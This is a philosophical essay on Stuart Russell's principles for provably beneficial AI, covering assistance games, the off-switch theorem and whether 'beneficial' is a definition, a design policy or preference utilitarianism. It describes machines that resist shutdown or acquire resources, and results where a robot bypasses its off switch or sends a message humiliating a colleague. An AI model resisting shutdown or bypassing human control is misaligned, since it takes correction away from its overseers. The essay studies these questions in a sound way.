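# Stuart Russell's principles for provably beneficial machines: definition, design policy or preference utilitarianism

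## The three principles and the question of what kind of claim they make

Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who wrote the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* with Peter Norvig. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argued that AI researchers had worked from a mistaken idea of what a good machine is, and he proposed three principles to replace it. The first is that a machine's only objective should be to realize human preferences as fully as it can. A mathematical model called the assistance game makes the principles precise, with a robot that must maximize a human's payoff without knowing at the start what that payoff is. The long-term aim is what Russell calls provably beneficial AI, meaning machines that come with a proof, from stated assumptions, that they serve the people they act for.

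It is unclear what kind of claim Russell's principles make. Someone who says that a beneficial machine is one that does what people want might be defining "beneficial", advising engineers, or stating a view about what is good. Each of these needs a different kind of support, and an objection to one may not apply to the others.

### The standard model and Russell's complaint

Russell starts from a definition of intelligence that he traces back to Aristotle, on which humans are intelligent to the extent that one can expect their actions to achieve their objectives (p. 9). AI researchers applied the same definition to machines. Since machines have no objectives of their own, people have to supply them. In what Russell calls the standard model (p. 10), people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine optimizes it. For example, a route planner gets a destination and a cost function, while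 a reinforcement learning system gets a reward function and learns behavior that maximizes reward over time. The same pattern appears outside AI, where control engineers minimize a cost, statisticians minimize an expected loss, and economists maximize the welfare of a group.

Russell complains that machines of this kind may "succeed too well" (p. 13). People are bad at writing down what they want. If designers reward a cleaning robot for each bit of dirt it picks up, its best plan is to dump the dirt out and pick it up again. Russell's real-world example is the software that selects content on social media. Its designers set it to maximize clicks, and he argues that it learned to change users into people whose clicks were easier to predict (pp. 8–9). In the book he blames this for a resurgence of fascism, among other things, which goes far beyond the evidence he gives. In a later essay, *Artificial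 Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he says only that the effect "may be contributing" to polarization, which is enough for his argument.

While machines are weak, a wrong objective is a nuisance, because someone can switch the machine off, correct the objective and try again (p. 172). A more capable machine with the same wrong objective, even without malice or consciousness, would have a reason to prevent being switched off, because it cannot achieve much once it is off, and a reason to acquire resources, because resources help with nearly any goal.

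Russell argues in *If We Succeed* (2022) that researchers erred by transferring to machines a definition that is perfectly reasonable for humans. He replaces "their objectives" with "our objectives", so that machines are *beneficial* to the extent that one can expect their actions to achieve our objectives (p. 11). Because those objectives are in us, all eight billion of us, the machine has to pursue a goal that it does not fully know.

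This uncertainty makes a difference only if the machine can get more evidence about the objective while it is running. A machine that assigns probabilities to several objectives and will never get more evidence about which is right can optimize their probability-weighted average, which is itself a fixed objective. This averaging is no longer valid if more evidence can arrive during operation. Russell therefore writes in the 2022 essay that the new model differs from the standard one in "the flow of preference information from humans to machines" while the machine is running. The standard model remains a special case, for tasks such as chess where people can state the objective completely and correctly.

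### The three principles

The principles appear on p. 173 of *Human Compatible*. The first is: "The machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences." Because this is its only objective, Russell's machine attaches no value to its own existence. It might protect itself to spare its owner the cost of repairs, but not because it wants to survive. The word "human" is also deliberate. The machine considers animals' interests through the weight that people give them, and Russell thinks it hard to defend building machines that care more about animals than humans do (pp. 174–175).

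The second principle is that "the machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are." Such a machine can treat people shouting at it to stop as evidence about their preferences, which a machine sure of its objective would have no reason to do. In one simple model, the off-switch game, the uncertain machine does best by letting the human switch it off.

The third principle is that "the ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behavior." Russell uses "behavior" broadly, to include requests, commands, inaction, artifacts and social structures. He does not mean that people always choose what they prefer. A chess player who loses has made a bad move, but a machine would be wrong to infer that the player wanted to lose. The principle also ties the word "preference" to something in the world. If a supposed preference made no difference to any choice a person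 made or would make, Russell thinks it would probably be meaningless to say that the preference exists (p. 177).

Russell introduces the principles by saying that he intends them "primarily" as a guide for researchers and developers, not as laws for AI systems to follow (p. 172). This is direct evidence for reading them as engineering policy, though "primarily" allows that they may be more than that.

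### What "preferences" covers

Russell uses "preference" to cover nearly everything that matters to a person, whereas in everyday speech the word suggests something fairly minor, such as a liking for aisle seats. In his sense, a preference is a ranking of whole future lives. His test is a thought experiment (pp. 26 and 173) in which you watch two films, each showing in full detail a future life you might lead, and each as vivid as living it. You could then say which life you preferred, or that you were indifferent.

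The 2022 essay has a more technical version, in which people have preferences among "lotteries over complete futures". A lottery here is a set of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. Lotteries matter because they allow one to measure how strongly a person prefers something. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if someone's preferences among lotteries obey certain axioms, one can assign a number $u(x)$, the *utility*, to each outcome $x$, such that the person prefers lottery $A$ to lottery $B$ exactly when

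$$\sum_x p_A(x)\,u(x) > \sum_x p_B(x)\,u(x).$$

One of the axioms is transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$ to prefer $A$ to $C$. Utility is different from money. Russell asked his graduate students what chance of winning a billion dollars would make them give up a guaranteed ten million, and they said around 50 percent (p. 23). If they had considered only expected dollars, any chance above 1 percent would have been enough.

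Utility is also not a measure of moral worth. Russell says he wrote "preferences" instead of "values" because "values" makes people think he wants to install a moral code, his own or somebody else's (pp. 177–178). He instead wants a separate model for each person on Earth, to predict which life that person would prefer.

Preferences in this broad sense can be about other people. Russell says it is perfectly rational to want a life of self-denial that reduces the suffering of others (p. 24). But his film test is narrower than the idea it illustrates. Suppose a man hopes that his estranged daughter is happy but will never hear of her again. The film of his future would look the same to him whether she is happy or miserable. Yet he cares which it is, and Russell says that preferences cover "everything you might care about" (p. 173). Russell's talk of complete futures covers this preference,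 although the film test misses it. This matters because a machine that gives people the lives they would most like to lead is not quite the same as one that brings about whatever they care about.

Russell admits that all this is an idealization. People's preferences change, and some of them are inconsistent. If you prefer plain pizza to pineapple, sausage to plain, and pineapple to sausage, no pizza will satisfy you, and the most a robot can do is respect the consistent part of your preferences, such as preferring any pizza to none (p. 27). To avoid catastrophe, he thinks a much weaker assumption is enough, namely that adults can recognize a catastrophic future when someone spells it out for them (p. 26). That seems right, but it supports only part of the programme. The first principle requires a machine to *maximize* the realization of preferences, and to do that the machine must do much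 more than distinguish catastrophes from everything else.

### The assistance game

The formal definition comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a paper that Russell co-wrote. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out what someone is after by watching what they do. On its own it is not what one wants from an assistant. A robot that watches a person in the morning should learn that she wants coffee, but it should not start to want coffee itself. It should want her to have it. An assistance game builds this in. It consists of

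$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle,$$

where

- $S$ is the set of possible states of the world;
- $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the actions open to the human and to the robot;
- $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$, given the present state and what both players do;
- $\Theta$ is the set of possible payoff parameters, one of which, $\theta$, encodes what the human wants, and only the human observes it;
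- $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ is the reward at each step, and both players receive it;
- $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ is the probability distribution over starting states and payoff parameters, and so contains the robot's prior over $\theta$;
- $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards.

Chance draws a starting state and a $\theta$ from $P_0$. At each step both players act, see what the other has done, and collect the same reward. A policy is a rule that takes a player from what it has observed to an action, and the best pair of policies maximizes

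$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right].$$

The robot never observes $\theta$, but it can use Bayes' rule to update its prior from the human's actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's updated belief about $\theta$, so the robot doesn't need to store the rest of the history. In this basic version, $\theta$ stays the same. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption for conversations in which people revise their goals.

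A small example from the 2016 paper, retold in *Human Compatible* (pp. 194–196), shows how the pieces work together. Harriet the human values a paperclip at $\theta$ dollars and a staple at $1-\theta$ dollars. Robbie the robot considers every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. Harriet moves first and makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. Robbie then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. If $\theta = 0.45$, Harriet working alone would make two staples, worth \$1.10, because one of each is worth only \$1.00. But when Robbie is watching, two staples would lead him to make 90 more, for a total of $92 \times 0.55 = \$50.60$, while one of each would lead him to make 50 of each, for a total of \$51.00. So she makes one of each, giving up ten cents of her own output to send him a better signal. The two options break even where $92(1-\theta) = 51$, which is at $\theta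 \approx 0.446$, and by symmetry the other switching point is at about 0.554. Robbie never learns $\theta$ exactly, but he learns enough to do what he would have done had he known it.

Russell correctly concludes that Robbie is "provably beneficial to Harriet" under the stated assumptions (p. 196). The benefit comes from the definition of the game, in which, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put it, "the robot's payoff is exactly the human's actual reward." If Robbie also received a small bonus for staying switched on, that would be a different game, not a counterexample to the theorems. The theorems show what follows once a robot has this payoff. They give no reason to build a robot with this payoff rather than another, or to think that what $\theta$ records is good for Harriet. Those reasons have to come from outside the mathematics, which raises the question of what kind of claim the principles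 make.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant that helps people build houses in the game Minecraft, where there are more than $10^{400}$ possible designs. Participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 4.0 for an expert human helper. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, adapted the assistance game to language-model assistants that must decide whether to ask a question or get on with the task, so far with simulated users. In these systems $\theta$ stands for something like the blueprint of a house or the intent behind a request, which is much narrower than a ranking of whole lives. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, found the first provably efficient learning algorithms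 for repeated play, which in the long run achieve about 63 percent of what the best fixed pair of policies would. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless the complexity classes RP and NP coincide.

### Definitions, policies and normative claims

A *stipulative definition* is a decision to use a word in a certain way. For example, a transport ministry might decide that "heavy vehicle" in its regulations means any vehicle over 3.5 tonnes. A driver who thinks his three-tonne van is heavy has not shown that the definition is false, though the threshold may be badly chosen or mislead people who forget it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) contrasts stipulative definitions with descriptive ones, which have to fit the way people already use the word. An explication falls between the two, keeping the central uses of a word and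 stipulating the rest for some purpose. "Beneficial" had a meaning long before Russell defined it, so it matters which kind of definition he was offering.

A *design policy* is a rule about what developers should build, such as "Fit every elevator with a brake that grips the rails if the cable snaps." Engineers judge this rule by whether the brake reduces deaths, what it costs, and whether another device would do better, not by whether the rule is true. The rule rests on the assumption that passengers should survive, which engineers who defend it don't normally argue for.

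A *normative claim* is a claim about what is good or what someone ought to do, such as "A doctor ought not to lie to a patient about a diagnosis." People who make this claim believe it is correct, and a government could not make it correct by passing a resolution. Those who disagree will look for a counterexample, perhaps a dying patient who has begged not to know.

The wording of the first principle leaves open what kind of claim it is. "The machine's only objective is ..." could describe the machine that deserves the name "beneficial", the one that developers would be wise to build, or the one that would act rightly. Russell's texts support more than one reading. He closes the 2022 essay by calling for "a change in the definition of AI itself", but he also offers the principles as a guide for developers. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he justifies the new definition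 by saying that machines "are not entitled to pursue their own objectives". This is the language of rights and permissions, which has no obvious place in a decision about how to use a word.

### Welfare, right action and metaethics

If the principles make a normative claim, it could be either of two quite different ones. One is a *theory of welfare*, an account of what makes a life go well for the person who lives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts these theories into three families. Hedonists say welfare consists in pleasure and the absence of pain. Desire theorists say it consists in getting what one wants. Objective-list theorists say some things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them.

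A *theory of right action* says what people ought to do. Utilitarianism, for example, holds that the only moral requirement is to maximize total well-being, but it leaves open what well-being is. Jeremy Bentham combined it with hedonism. Someone can also accept a desire theory of welfare and reject utilitarianism. They might hold that your sister's life goes better when she gets what she wants, but that you still may not rob a stranger to pay for it.

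Preference utilitarianism, which the economist John Harsanyi defended, says that the right act is the one that most satisfies everyone's preferences, counted equally. Besides the idea that satisfying preferences is good for people, it requires a rule of *aggregation*, which combines many people's preferences into one objective, and the claim that nothing else bears on what is right. The basic assistance game has only one human, so it needs no aggregation rule. When Russell first raises the case of many humans, he provisionally treats everyone equally and notes the resemblance to utilitarianism himself (p. 174).

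Russell's definition on p. 11 is close to a theory of welfare, because it concerns benefit, and he insists that benefit is always *to* someone when he writes of a "recipient-specific notion of benefit" (p. 173). His first principle looks more like a theory of right action, at least for machines, because it gives a machine the one thing it is to maximize. One could consistently accept the definition and reject the principle. For example, one might agree that a machine benefits people by achieving their objectives, and still want it never to deceive anyone, even when a deception would satisfy more preferences.

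All of this belongs to *normative ethics*, the study of what is good and what we ought to do. *Metaethics* is the study of the nature of ethical claims. Its questions, according to Schroeder's *Normative Ethics and Metaethics* (2015), include what it means to call something good and whether anything in the world corresponds to such claims. "Lying to patients is wrong" is a normative claim. "People who say that lying is wrong are voicing disapproval and not reporting a fact" is a metaethical claim, as is moral error theory, the view that moral claims purport to state objective truths but no such truths exist. The two are easy to confuse when the subject is preferences. One person says the only good thing is for people to get what they prefer. Another says there are no facts about goodness, so we may as well go by what people prefer. Both might endorse Russell's first principle, but only the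 first person has made a claim about what is good.

### Falsity, justification and scope

Three questions separate the readings: whether the principle can be false, what would justify it, and whom it binds.

If the first principle stipulates what "beneficial" means, it cannot be false. It could still be useless if the term applied to nothing, and Russell remarks that "beneficial" would have no meaning if humans did not care about what happens (p. 189). If the principle is a design policy, it is not strictly true or false either, but it rests on predictions that experience could refute, such as the prediction that machines built this way will accept correction. If it is a moral theory, it can itself be false, and one case in which a machine did wrong by satisfying preferences as fully as possible would be enough to refute it.

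Each kind of claim needs a different justification. A stipulated definition has to be convenient and not misleading. A design policy needs theorems, experiments and a comparison with the alternatives, as well as an audience that wants what the policy delivers. Preference utilitarianism can't rely on any of these. Even if every assumption in a proof that Robbie helps Harriet get her paperclips were true of real people, the proof would be no evidence that getting what one prefers is what matters morally.

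A stipulated definition applies only to people who adopt its vocabulary. A policy applies to people who build AI systems and share its aim, which fits whom Russell says he wrote the principles for. A utilitarian moral theory applies to everyone who acts, which fits Russell's texts poorly. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he says that the old definition of intelligence is reasonable for humans because "we are entitled to pursue our own objectives." Preference utilitarianism allows nobody that entitlement, and would put Harriet, deciding how to spend her own evening, under the same requirement as Robbie.

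## The case for reading "beneficial" as a definition

The sentence that introduces "beneficial" in *Human Compatible* looks like a definition. Russell leads into it with "So let's try this" (p. 11), and he wrote it by changing two words in his definition of an intelligent machine, which he had copied from his definition of an intelligent human.

| Term | Whose actions | Whose objectives |
|---|---|---|
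| Intelligent human | The human's | The human's |
| Intelligent machine | The machine's | The machine's |
| Beneficial machine | The machine's | Humans' |

All three fit one template, in which one can expect A's actions to achieve B's objectives. Russell calls A intelligent if A and B are the same, and beneficial to B if they differ. This explains why he ends *If We Succeed* by asking AI researchers to move from a "unary" notion of intelligence to a "binary" notion of machines that are beneficial for humans.

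He also marks "beneficial" as a technical term. He says people can build machines that are beneficial "in exactly this sense" (p. 12). In the *Science Focus* article "How to make AI that works, for us", he numbers the three definitions and then writes of machines that are "provably beneficial in this sense." People usually add "in this sense" when they know a word has other senses.

Russell treats benefit as relative to a recipient, so a machine is beneficial to humans and not to cockroaches (p. 173). "Beneficial" in this sense works like "poisonous". Chocolate is poisonous to dogs and harmless to people, and it makes no sense to ask whether it is poisonous without saying to whom. A planet covered in paperclips might be ideal for an iron-eating bacterium, and Russell asks who could say that the bacterium is wrong, "absent some notion that human preferences matter" (p. 166). He therefore recognizes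 that siding with humans requires a further premise, which the definition does not contain.

His remark that "beneficial" would have no meaning if humans did not care what happens also makes the link between benefit and preference a matter of meaning. By caring he means having roughly coherent and fairly stable preferences about the future (p. 189). The everyday word does not depend on such preferences. A vaccine benefits a newborn baby, who has no stable preferences about next year. If Russell were reporting how English speakers use "beneficial", the baby would be a counterexample. If he is laying down how he will use it, the baby shows only that his meaning is narrower than the usual one. (A machine that vaccinated babies would still be beneficial in his sense, but to the parents.)

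I think the textual case is strong for the sentence on p. 11 but does not extend to the first principle. Under the definition, a machine can be more or less beneficial, depending only on what it does. A pocket calculator is modestly beneficial in this sense because it gives people the sums they want. The first principle is about what a machine aims at, and it allows only one aim. That requirement does not follow from the meaning of "beneficial", since a well-built machine with several aims might do more for people than a badly built machine with the right one.

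### What "provably" adds

Russell sketches the kind of theorem he would eventually like to see (p. 187). It would start from a description of a machine's components, how they connect to each other and to the environment, and what internal rewards its learning algorithms optimize. It would conclude that the machine's behavior is very probably close in value, for humans, to the best that any machine with the same computing power and physical abilities could do. In symbols, the conclusion might be

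$$\Pr\Big(V_H(\pi) \ge \max_{\pi' \in \Pi} V_H(\pi') - \varepsilon\Big) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where $\pi$ is the machine's behavior, $\Pi$ is the set of behaviors possible with those resources, $V_H$ is the value of a behavior for humans, and $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small. Russell compares the machine with the best feasible behavior because optimal behavior is out of reach even in Go. He settles for high probability because a learning machine can be unlucky. If a fair roulette wheel landed on zero forty times in a row, a sensible machine would conclude that someone had rigged it. The theorem also has to hold however intelligent the components become.

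This formula defines "beneficial" through $V_H$, which measures value by people's preferences. The rest of the formula is about how close the machine comes to the maximum. Proving that a machine is beneficial therefore adds confidence that it will do well on this measure, but gives no further reason to use the measure. Russell says of proofs in general that they "merely make explicit what was already implicit" (p. 185).

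Russell uses structural engineering to show how such proofs could help in practice (p. 186). An engineer's analysis may begin "Let AB be a rigid beam", where "rigid" means that the beam never bends. No such beam exists, but the analysis is still useful if the forces it predicts would bend a real beam only slightly. It fails for a beam under heavy compression, where a small bend increases the sideways force, which bends the beam further, until it collapses. The engineer then assumes a flexible beam of a certain stiffness. This beam is imaginary too, since real beams have tiny flaws that can grow into cracks, but it is closer to the truth. Russell says that assuming a rational human is like assuming a rigid beam, and probably much worse, because people are not even close to rational (p. 189).

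Russell draws a less comfortable comparison with computer security. A protocol can be provably secure and still leak a password to someone who listens to the keyboard, because the proof treats typing as a purely digital process (p. 187). Similarly, a proof that a program can never overwrite its own code does not rule out the program persuading people to rewrite it (p. 188).

Both comparisons are about false assumptions. Russell also warns that a proof of safety may succeed because "the definition of safety is too weak" (p. 189), and the comparison with a beam is less helpful for that problem. Engineers agree on whether a bridge has fallen down, but people disagree about whether getting what you want is good for you, and more realistic assumptions about human behavior would not settle that disagreement.

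Russell calls the phrase "provably beneficial" "an aspiration rather than a promise" (p. 184), and in 2019 he thought AI researchers were a long way from proving a theorem of this kind for really intelligent machines. One obstacle was that they had no clear mathematical definition of what it means for a machine to have a purpose (p. 209). For example, AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was rewarded for winning in training, but in a position it evaluated as lost, it chose moves more or less at random and set no traps for its opponent. Saying that its purpose was to win is therefore an oversimplification. Russell concludes that arguments starting from "suppose that robot R has purpose P" cannot lead to theorems about real machines (p. 210). This is much more awkward for the first principle, which gives a machine a purpose, than for the definition on p. 11, which requires only that the machine's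 actions tend to get people what they want.

### The off-switch result

The programme's best-known theorem is about whether a robot will let a person switch it off. In Russell's example (pp. 197–199), Robbie has found Harriet an expensive hotel and doesn't know how much she would like it, given the price. He considers every net value between −40 and +60 equally likely. He has three options:

- He can book the hotel at once, which is worth the average of the range, +10.
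- He can switch himself off, which is worth 0.
- He can tell Harriet his plan and wait. There is a 40 percent chance that she would dislike the hotel, in which case she switches him off, for a value of 0. There is a 60 percent chance that she would like it, in which case she lets him go ahead, for an average of +30. Waiting is therefore worth $0.4 \times 0 + 0.6 \times 30 = +18$.

So Robbie does best by waiting. On average he gains 8 more than by booking at once, because Harriet rules out the bad hotels, which come up 40 percent of the time and have an average value of −20.

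The general proof takes two lines (p. 316). If $P(u)$ is Robbie's probability density over the plan's value $u$ to Harriet, then

$$EU(\text{act}) = \int_{-\infty}^{0} u\,P(u)\,du + \int_{0}^{\infty} u\,P(u)\,du, \qquad EU(\text{wait}) = \int_{0}^{\infty} u\,P(u)\,du.$$

The first integral is never positive, so waiting is at least as good as acting. The value of waiting is never negative, so it is also at least as good as switching off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, expressed the robot's incentive to wait as the smaller of its two margins of victory,

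$$\Delta = \min\{\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\ \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\},$$

which is $\min\{18, 8\} = 8$ for the hotel. The incentive is strictly positive whenever the robot thinks that the plan might be good and might be bad.

The theorem assumes that Harriet's decision tracks what she wants. If Robbie treated her decision as a random event, like lightning, waiting would never beat the better of his other two options. If she instead makes the wrong decision a fraction $e$ of the time, whatever the stakes, waiting is worth $18(1-e) - 8e = 18 - 26e$, which falls below +10 once she errs more than about 31 percent of the time. Robbie should also book without asking if asking lowers Harriet's payoff by more than 8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept such consequences. In their example, it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to offer a toddler a big red off switch. They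 also proved that a robot that is certain of the human's preferences will defer only if the human is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) has a similar result, that a robot dealing with an imperfectly rational human will leave its off switch alone only if the robot is uncertain.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) gives two more reasons why a machine might not defer. It might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not learn people's actual preferences. In Russell's example of the second problem (p. 201), Robbie starts out certain that Harriet values a paperclip at between 25 and 75 cents, when she actually values it at 12 cents. As evidence comes in, he grows ever more confident that she values it at 25 cents, and eventually stops asking.

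The theorem can fail even when the human is perfectly rational and the robot shares her payoff exactly. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, drops the assumption that the human knows everything the robot knows. In its example, a woman wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs operating system version 1.0 or 2.0, and only her assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely. Running legacy code is worth +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. Running modern code is worth −5 on version 1.0, where it crashes the computer, and +5 on version 2.0. If the assistant always asks first, the best she can do is approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average of +1. If the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only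 about modern code, the average rises to +1.75.

By Russell's definition, the assistant that sometimes bypasses the off switch is the more beneficial of the two, because we can expect it to do more for the woman's objectives. The definition does not mention control, so a beneficial machine need not be one that people can always stop. Deference follows from the definition only under further assumptions.

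### The same proof with a cruel preference

Suppose Harriet dislikes her colleague Tom, and Robbie has found an embarrassing private message of Tom's that he could forward to the whole office. Robbie is unsure what this would be worth to Harriet, since she would enjoy Tom's humiliation but might hate being found out. As in the hotel example, he considers every value between −40 and +60 equally likely.

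Forwarding the message at once is still worth +10, switching off 0 and waiting +18. The integrals are also unchanged, because $u$ enters them only as a number, and the proof doesn't depend on what Harriet's utility is about. So if she tells Robbie to go ahead, he has been provably beneficial to her.

A robot that assists Tom instead of Harriet, and is unsure how much he would like it to block the message, has the same reason to consult him and is provably beneficial to him. The two theorems don't contradict each other, because each concerns benefit to a different person. But neither gives a manufacturer a reason to build one robot rather than the other. The proof doesn't show that Harriet's preference ought to be satisfied. If it did, it would show the same for Tom's, and at most one of the two preferences can be satisfied.

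The first principle is about human preferences in general, so a machine that followed it would count Tom's preferences along with Harriet's. But Tom's protection then comes from a rule for weighing people against each other, and the off-switch proof contains no such rule. In his lecture slides *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell proposes to "zero out" sadistic preferences. By the bare definition, this would make a machine less beneficial to the sadist, so Russell must be relying on some further view about which preferences should count.

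### Moore's open question

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore gave a general argument against defining "good" as pleasure, as what people desire, or as anything else of the kind. Whatever the definition, someone who understands all the words can still sensibly ask whether an act that fits it is good. If the definition gave the meaning of "good", the question would be as silly as asking whether a bachelor is married.

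If we know that Robbie's message to the office will achieve Harriet's objectives, it is silly to ask whether it is beneficial to her in Russell's sense, because his definition makes the answer yes. But we can still sensibly ask whether the message is good, and most people would say no. We can even ask whether it is good for her, since one might think that spite is bad for the person who indulges it.

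This doesn't refute Russell's definition, because a stipulation makes no claim about what "good" already means. But an argument from "this machine is beneficial in Russell's sense" to "this machine is good" needs another premise. Russell seems to agree with the general point, since he cites David Hume with approval for the view that one cannot deduce moral imperatives from natural facts (p. 167). Harriet's preferences are natural facts, and so is a machine's likely response to them.

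Moore's argument is weaker than it looks as an argument about what goodness is. For most of history, someone who understood the word "water" could sensibly have asked whether water was H₂O, even though it was. Likewise, benefit might consist in getting what one prefers, even though the two expressions differ in meaning. This reply would protect a theory of welfare like the desire theory from Moore's argument. But anyone who gives it is claiming to have discovered what benefit is and, unlike someone who merely stipulates a definition, has to defend that claim against rival theories.

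### Persuasive definitions

In the 1930s, the philosopher Charles Stevenson described how people can use definitions to change attitudes. Some words both describe something and express approval of it. A *persuasive definition* changes what such a word describes but keeps the approval. Suppose people admire "culture", by which they mean wide reading and good manners. A speaker tells them that true culture is imaginative sensitivity. If the definition catches on, they will start to admire imaginative sensitivity, though nobody has given them a reason to.

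"Beneficial" is also a word of approval. On one slide, Russell follows his three definitions with "We need machines to be provably beneficial." Nearly everyone would agree with this before checking what "beneficial" means. If he had instead used an invented term, such as "H-serving", for a machine whose actions can be expected to achieve H's objectives, the sentence would be "We need machines to be provably H-serving." That may still be true, but readers would want to know who H is and what H wants.

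I don't think Russell's definition is a trick. He tells readers several times that he is using a special sense, and he treats "intelligent", also a word of approval, in the same way. He says that people "don't want machines that are *intelligent* in this sense" (p. 10), which makes sense only if he isn't using the word as praise. But he is not consistent. He avoided "values" because of its moral overtones but kept "beneficial", which has just as many. On his slide about the off-switch game, he writes "Theorem: robot is provably beneficial" without repeating the special sense or saying whom the robot benefits, so a reader could easily take this for a proof that the robot is good.

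### Explication

Rudolf Carnap, in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), used the word *explication* for replacing a vague everyday concept with an exact one. An explication can be better or worse, but not true or false. Carnap asked that the new concept be similar enough to the old one, exact, fruitful (supporting many general laws), and as simple as the other requirements allow. In one of his examples, zoologists replaced the everyday concept of "fish", which had included whales, with a narrower one about which they could say much more.

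I think this is the best version of the definitional reading, because it explains why Russell gives reasons for his definition. His concept is simple and reasonably similar to the everyday one. People usually want things that are good for them, so a machine that gets them what they want will usually benefit them in the ordinary sense too. The two concepts differ for babies, animals, and anyone who wants something harmful.

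Without a rule for combining different people's objectives, the concept of benefit is exact only for one person at a time. In a two-player assistance game, benefit is an expected sum of rewards, which one can compute. In the definition on p. 11, "our objectives" are those of eight billion people who want incompatible things, and the definition includes no rule for combining them.

The definition does best on fruitfulness, since it has led to results that make it worth having. People used to argue about whether a machine would resist being switched off mostly by telling stories about robots. With benefit defined as the human's expected payoff, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could prove that under certain conditions a machine will not resist, and Garber and colleagues could prove that under others it sometimes should resist. Garber and colleagues also found that giving the human more information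 can make the robot defer to her less, which few people would have guessed.

But a concept can be fruitful for one purpose and not for another. A bishop deciding what Catholics may eat on Fridays doesn't need to use the zoologists' definition of fish. Someone who wants to know what makes a life go well, or whether Robbie should forward Tom's message, has no more reason to use Russell's definition of "beneficial". His explication has proved useful in the theory of how machines respond to people, but that is no evidence that it would be useful in ethics.

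### "Entitled", "obliged" and "more sensible"

The main evidence against a purely definitional reading is that some of Russell's reasons sound moral. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he says that machines are not entitled to pursue their own objectives and will be "obliged" to pursue ours.

"Obliged" probably doesn't imply a duty here. It comes in a sentence about the machine's situation, in which it has to pursue objectives it does not fully know. One could also say that a thermostat is obliged to turn on the heating at 18 degrees, meaning only that someone built it that way.

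The word "entitled" is harder to read as part of a definition. On Russell's account, machines have no objectives until people supply them, so they have none of their own for him to forbid. The sentence makes more sense as a rule that people should not build machines with objectives separate from ours. That would fit his remark that he wrote the principles mainly to guide developers, but it is still a normative claim. Russell makes another on p. 214, where he says that humans, unlike machines, have individual rights that may conflict with a supposed obligation to act for others. He expects people to require robots to sacrifice their existence to save human lives. No definition of "beneficial" implies that machines lack rights.

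It is less clear that the programme needs the claim about entitlement. *If We Succeed* shares many sentences with the other essay, but at this point Russell instead says that it is "not rational for humans to deploy machines that pursue fixed objectives" when those objectives may well differ from their own. Someone with no views about rights could accept this prudential reason, and it supports the new definition equally well. Since the surrounding argument is nearly the same in both essays, I doubt that it depends much on the moral version.

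Both essays call the new definition "more sensible", which is what one would say of an explication, since definitions can be sensible or foolish for a given purpose. The stronger remark in *Human Compatible*, that "the very definition of success in AI is wrong" (p. 13), can be read the same way. Although a stipulation cannot be false, it can be unsuited to its purpose. This is Russell's complaint about the standard model, since he objects to what happens when people build machines to fit it.

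### What the definition leaves unjustified

A defender of the definitional reading can accept most of these points and reply that a definition does not have to prove that people's objectives are worth achieving, because people already want to achieve them. Harriet doesn't need a philosophical argument to be interested in machines that help her get what she wants. Russell's broad use of "preference" strengthens this reply. If Harriet's preferences include her moral convictions, her concern for Tom and her hopes for her own character, then Moore's question, "This would bring about everything I care about, but is it any good?", is nearly closed for her.

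I think this reply works for Harriet when she is choosing a machine for herself and is content with her own preferences. It doesn't work for Tom, who can accept the definition, agree that Robbie is provably beneficial to Harriet, and still object to Robbie's existence without contradicting himself. It also doesn't settle whether the company that makes Robbie should sell him to her.

The definition also includes no reason why the recipients should be humans. One could define machines that are beneficial to cockroaches in the same way, and if cockroaches had suitable preferences, one could prove the same theorems about those machines. Few of Russell's readers will object to the choice of humans, but they prefer it because of what they want or what they think matters, and the word "beneficial" gives them no extra reason.

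Someone can accept the definition and still reject the first principle, just as people can agree on what "profitable" means without agreeing that a company should do nothing but maximize profit. Moving from the definition to the claim that we need provably beneficial machines requires either an argument about what people will gain by building them or a moral view about whose preferences count.

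## The case for reading the principles as a design policy

Russell defends his principles mostly by describing what people stand to gain by following them and what they risk by not doing so. Chapter 7 of *Human Compatible* opens with something like an engineering brief (p. 171), which is to design machines intelligent enough to help with difficult problems while making sure they never behave in ways that make us "seriously unhappy". He contrasts this with trying to control a highly intelligent machine that arrives ready-made, which he thinks is close to hopeless.

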